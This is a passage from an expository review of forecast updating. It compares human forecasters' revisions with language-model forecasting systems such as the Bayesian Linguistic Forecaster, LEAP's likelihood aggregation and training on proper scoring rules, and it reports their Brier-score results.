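Small revisions are partly to be expected from anyone who updates correctly and often. If the first forecast is 0.30, the squared revisions should add up to 0.21 on average, including the final jump to 0 or 1. Four equal-sized revisions would then be about 0.23 each, and 21 would be about 0.10 each. The expected total is smaller when a well-informed first forecast is closer to 0 or 1. Atanasov and colleagues accounted for the number of revisions when they tested revision size, so frequency alone doesn't explain their result, but the quality of the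 first forecast might.

According to Scientific American, people who received an hour of training made smaller and more frequent revisions than the control group and forecast more accurately. Because the project assigned the training randomly, this is some evidence that the training caused both differences. Atanasov and colleagues also report that the size of revisions statistically accounted for part of the effect of training on accuracy. However, the project did not randomly assign the size of revisions. If training improves first forecasts, people will have less to correct, and their revisions will shrink even if smaller revisions do nothing for accuracy.

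Telling forecasters to make smaller revisions would help some and harm others. Halving every revision would correct a forecaster with an evidence sensitivity of 2, but it would make one who already updated correctly under-react. Many people in the tournament could probably have benefited from the advice, since Augenblick and Rabin found that the tournament's forecasts moved too much.

The written reasons people give with their first forecasts also indicate some of their skill. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, had a language model look for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as the use of base rates or oversimplification, in 55,463 explanations from the tournament. They used only the first explanation each person gave for a question. A score built from the patterns had a correlation of 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over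 a season, and it identified weak forecasters better than it identified the very best. The score helps an organization choose forecasters, but the study doesn't show that teaching people to write higher-scoring explanations would make them more accurate.

### Giving a model a running record of its beliefs

Many AI forecasters search the web repeatedly and add each result to a growing body of text. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, that also keeps a structured record of a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open.

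At each step, the model reads the question, the earlier records and the latest results. In one response it writes an updated record, explains why its probability changed, and chooses what to do next, such as running another search or submitting its forecast. It can take up to ten steps. The system runs this process five times for each question and combines the forecasts.

The model writes a new probability after reading the evidence. Despite the name, no formula makes that number follow Bayes' rule. Murphy illustrates this with a run in which the model forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The forecast started at 0.50 and fell to 0.05 after a first search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. It then rose to 0.65 after the model learned of a presidential order and a change on Google Maps. The first revision implies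 a likelihood ratio of 1/19, and the second implies a ratio of about 35.

The forecast stayed at 0.65 for seven more steps, then dropped to 0.28 when the model submitted it. The drop came without any new search result, when the model combined two earlier observations that together suggested the site used fixed images someone would have to redraw. The site did not display the name, so the last revision improved the forecast, but the model should have made it as soon as it had the evidence. The other four runs did not make this connection, and the five forecasts averaged 0.57.

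Murphy ran the same search system with and without the record on 400 past questions from ForecastBench. The table shows the record's effect on the Brier Index, where higher is better.

| Model | Score without the record | Change with the record | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 | −0.86 to 0.002 |

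The two Gemini models' gains came mostly from prediction market questions, where the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.094 to 0.030 for Gemini 3.1 Pro but rose slightly for GPT-5.4. The record may therefore help models in much the same way training helps people, by making their forecasts more consistent.

The system gives the model the market price, which may explain some of this. Without the record, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 on market questions, worse than the 81.5 it would have scored by repeating the price. With the record, it scored 84.2. Writing down a probability at every step may have kept the model from moving away from a good initial estimate for weak reasons. Murphy did not test this explanation, and notes that the record could also have led to better searches.

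The complete system scored 73.3 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 69.9 for a simple rule that used market prices on some questions and base rates on the others. It also did significantly better than Cassi AI's system on the same questions. Because these were past questions, searches could return later information. Murphy filtered the search results to remove it, and a second model flagged only 1.5% of the remaining results as leaks.

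The system has no special way to handle repeated evidence. The model may or may not detect from its record that it has already counted a story. In a smaller test, Murphy discarded everything except the latest record and the newest results, and the score rose by 2.4 points, though the interval, from −0.17 to 4.36, includes zero. At least, old pages don't seem essential once the model has summarized them.

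### Leaving the arithmetic to a formula

Murphy also tried a version that does apply Bayes' rule. After each search, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen, and in a separate request, how typical they would be if it were not. The formula was

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + α × sum of log[(rating if yes + 0.5) / (rating if no + 0.5)]

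The factor α is included because search results overlap. Without it, five pages about one announcement would count as five pieces of evidence. But α shrinks all evidence equally, repeated or not. Suppose the union hall report gets ratings of 8 and 3, a likelihood ratio of 2.4. With an α of 0.35, the report raises the forecast from 0.30 to 0.37, and a second report with the same ratings raises it to 0.44. If the ratings are right, the forecast after both reports should be 0.51 when the second is a copy of the first and 0.72 when it is independent.

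On 80 questions, the starting forecasts scored 63.1 on the Brier Index, the best version of the formula scored 65.7, and the ordinary system, which lets the model choose its own probability, scored 70.4. In terms of Brier scores, the formula produced about two fifths of the improvement that the ordinary system did from the same evidence. This comparison slightly favoured the formula, because Murphy chose α to suit these questions. Asking the model directly for a likelihood ratio worked even less well, and the model often got even the direction wrong.

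Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, had more success with a formula. Their system's name is short for "Likelihood Elicitation and Aggregation for Probabilistic forecasting", and it is unrelated to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, also called LEAP. It starts once another program has finished collecting evidence, and works as follows:

1. It sets a prior from past data, such as recent share prices. If there are none, a language model supplies a prior without seeing the evidence, or the system gives every answer an equal chance.
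2. The model reads one piece of evidence at a time, without seeing the others or the current forecast. It labels how strongly the evidence supports or opposes each answer and names the original source.
3. The system keeps only one piece of evidence from each source.
4. It repeats the request for each remaining piece and gives the evidence less weight if the labels disagree.
5. A fixed table turns the labels into likelihoods, and a formula combines them with the prior.

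On questions where each answer is separately true or false, the label "strong support" means a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.15, or 5.7, before any adjustments. If the model gave the union hall report that label, the forecast would rise from 0.30 to 0.71 instead of to 0.46. The formula does the arithmetic correctly, but an error in the label or the table makes the forecast wrong too.

Chen and colleagues gave the same evidence to LEAP and to a model that read everything at once. Of the 347 tasks, 157 were forecasting questions and the rest were research questions whose answers someone already knew. LEAP's top answer was correct more often with all five models they tried, by 2 to 8 percentage points. The Brier score clearly improved for three models and was about the same or slightly worse for two.

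They then tested the system with parts removed on 60 of the tasks, using GPT-5.4-mini. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the probability given to the top answer and how often that answer was right.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads all the evidence at once | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| The same, with LEAP's prior | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| LEAP without its prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
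| LEAP without removing shared sources | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| LEAP without repeated requests | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| Full LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

The prior mattered most. Giving the same prior to the model that read all the evidence at once closed about 28% of the gap, so most of LEAP's advantage came from treating the evidence separately. Removing shared sources cut the average number of pieces of evidence from 5.1 to 4.4 and greatly improved calibration, as expected if repeated stories had made the forecasts too confident.

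This method works better for exact copies than for partly related reports. In the cases that Shao and colleagues constructed, three reports from one source could provide as much evidence as 1.7 independent reports, but LEAP would count them as one if it recognized the source and as three if it didn't. The model also has to identify each article's source from that article alone, so LEAP could count a story twice if a rewritten version doesn't show where it came from.

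The system also doesn't check whether the evidence repeats the prior. Chen and colleagues show this, apparently by accident, in a forecast of Apple's highest share price on a particular day. The prior came from the last seven daily highs. The evidence included the previous day's high, $250.74, which was presumably one of the seven, and the formula gave it about a fifth of the total weight. Here the repetition barely moved the forecast, but it made it more confident than it should have been.

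It is also hard to tell from LEAP's scores whether it gives evidence the right weight. The Brier score rose from 0.206 to 0.217 when Chen and colleagues halved the strength of every likelihood, and to 0.214 when they doubled it. With 60 tasks, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

A formula helped Chen and colleagues but not Murphy, partly because their baselines differed. Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a model that read all the evidence at once, while Murphy's baseline was a model that had revised its forecast step by step. LEAP also removes shared sources instead of shrinking everything. Both studies suggest that models judge a piece of evidence better when they classify it roughly than when they supply a precise ratio.

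### Training models on outcomes

Another approach is to change the model rather than the procedure. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about past news, each with summaries of articles from before a cutoff date. The model wrote eight forecasts for each question, and a scoring rule graded them against the outcome. Training made the model more likely to produce the reasoning behind forecasts that scored better than the average of the eight.

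Suppose there were only two forecasts, 0.2 and 0.6, and the event happened. Their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40. Training strengthens the reasoning that led to 0.6 and weakens the reasoning that led to 0.2 by the same amount, whether or not either was sound.

Turtel and colleagues compared five proper scoring rules, all of which reward honest probabilities. On 965 new questions, every trained version had a better Brier score than the original model. The researchers also used the BIN model to estimate where the gains came from. The last three columns give each source's contribution as a percentage of the original model's Brier score.

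| Reward used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | – | – | – |
| Log loss | 0.165 | 0.043 | 6.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 5.8% | 0.4% | 3.7% |

Both rewards led to the same accuracy in somewhat different ways. Training on log loss removed more noise, while training on the Brier score extracted more information. This difference persisted when Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with each reward, but the small differences in accuracy did not.

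In both cases, about 60% of the gain came from less bias, whereas a tutorial about bias mainly reduced noise in people's forecasts. Only 28.5% of the events in the test happened, and the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the original did. A model could achieve part of that gain by learning that most events in the news don't happen, without reading the articles any better. The additional information is more promising, since a model can't get it by lowering every forecast.

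The outcome of any one question also gives a forecaster little information about how far to move. After the union hall report, the forecast should rise from 0.30 to 0.46, but 54% of the time no strike follows. In those cases, training favours a forecast that ignored the report over one that used it correctly. These errors cancel out over many questions, but forecasters learn slowly this way.

In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) instead propose training a model to imitate a reasoner that follows Bayes' rule. In the port example, this reasoner would answer 0.46 whether or not a strike followed, so each training example would teach the right revision directly. But the reasoner needs to know the likelihoods, and nobody knows them for a real news story, so a model taught this way still has to learn elsewhere how strong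 the story is as evidence.

### Better updating or only better forecasts?

Most of these studies scored final forecasts and did not check whether revisions were the right size. Murphy's system records a probability after every step, and LEAP can calculate how much each article changed its forecast, but neither study compared those changes with the correct ones. Turtel and colleagues never gave their models the same question with and without an article. Training led people to make smaller, more frequent revisions, but such revisions are not necessarily more accurate.

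The coin-toss and biology tests described earlier come closer, though neither used news. In Li and colleagues' tests, writing down the counts brought the models close to the correct weights. The Qwen model that Igoe and colleagues trained over-reacted less than one that answered without reasoning.

Noise is easier to remove from a model than from a person. A person who forecasts the same question five times will remember the earlier answers, so organizations have to reduce noise through training or teams. A model can start over each time. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier score of Turtel and colleagues' original model from 0.186 to 0.179, about a third of the gain from training. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that averaging people's forecasts also works almost entirely by reducing noise. But if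 a model treats a reprint as new evidence in all five runs, the median will contain the same mistake.
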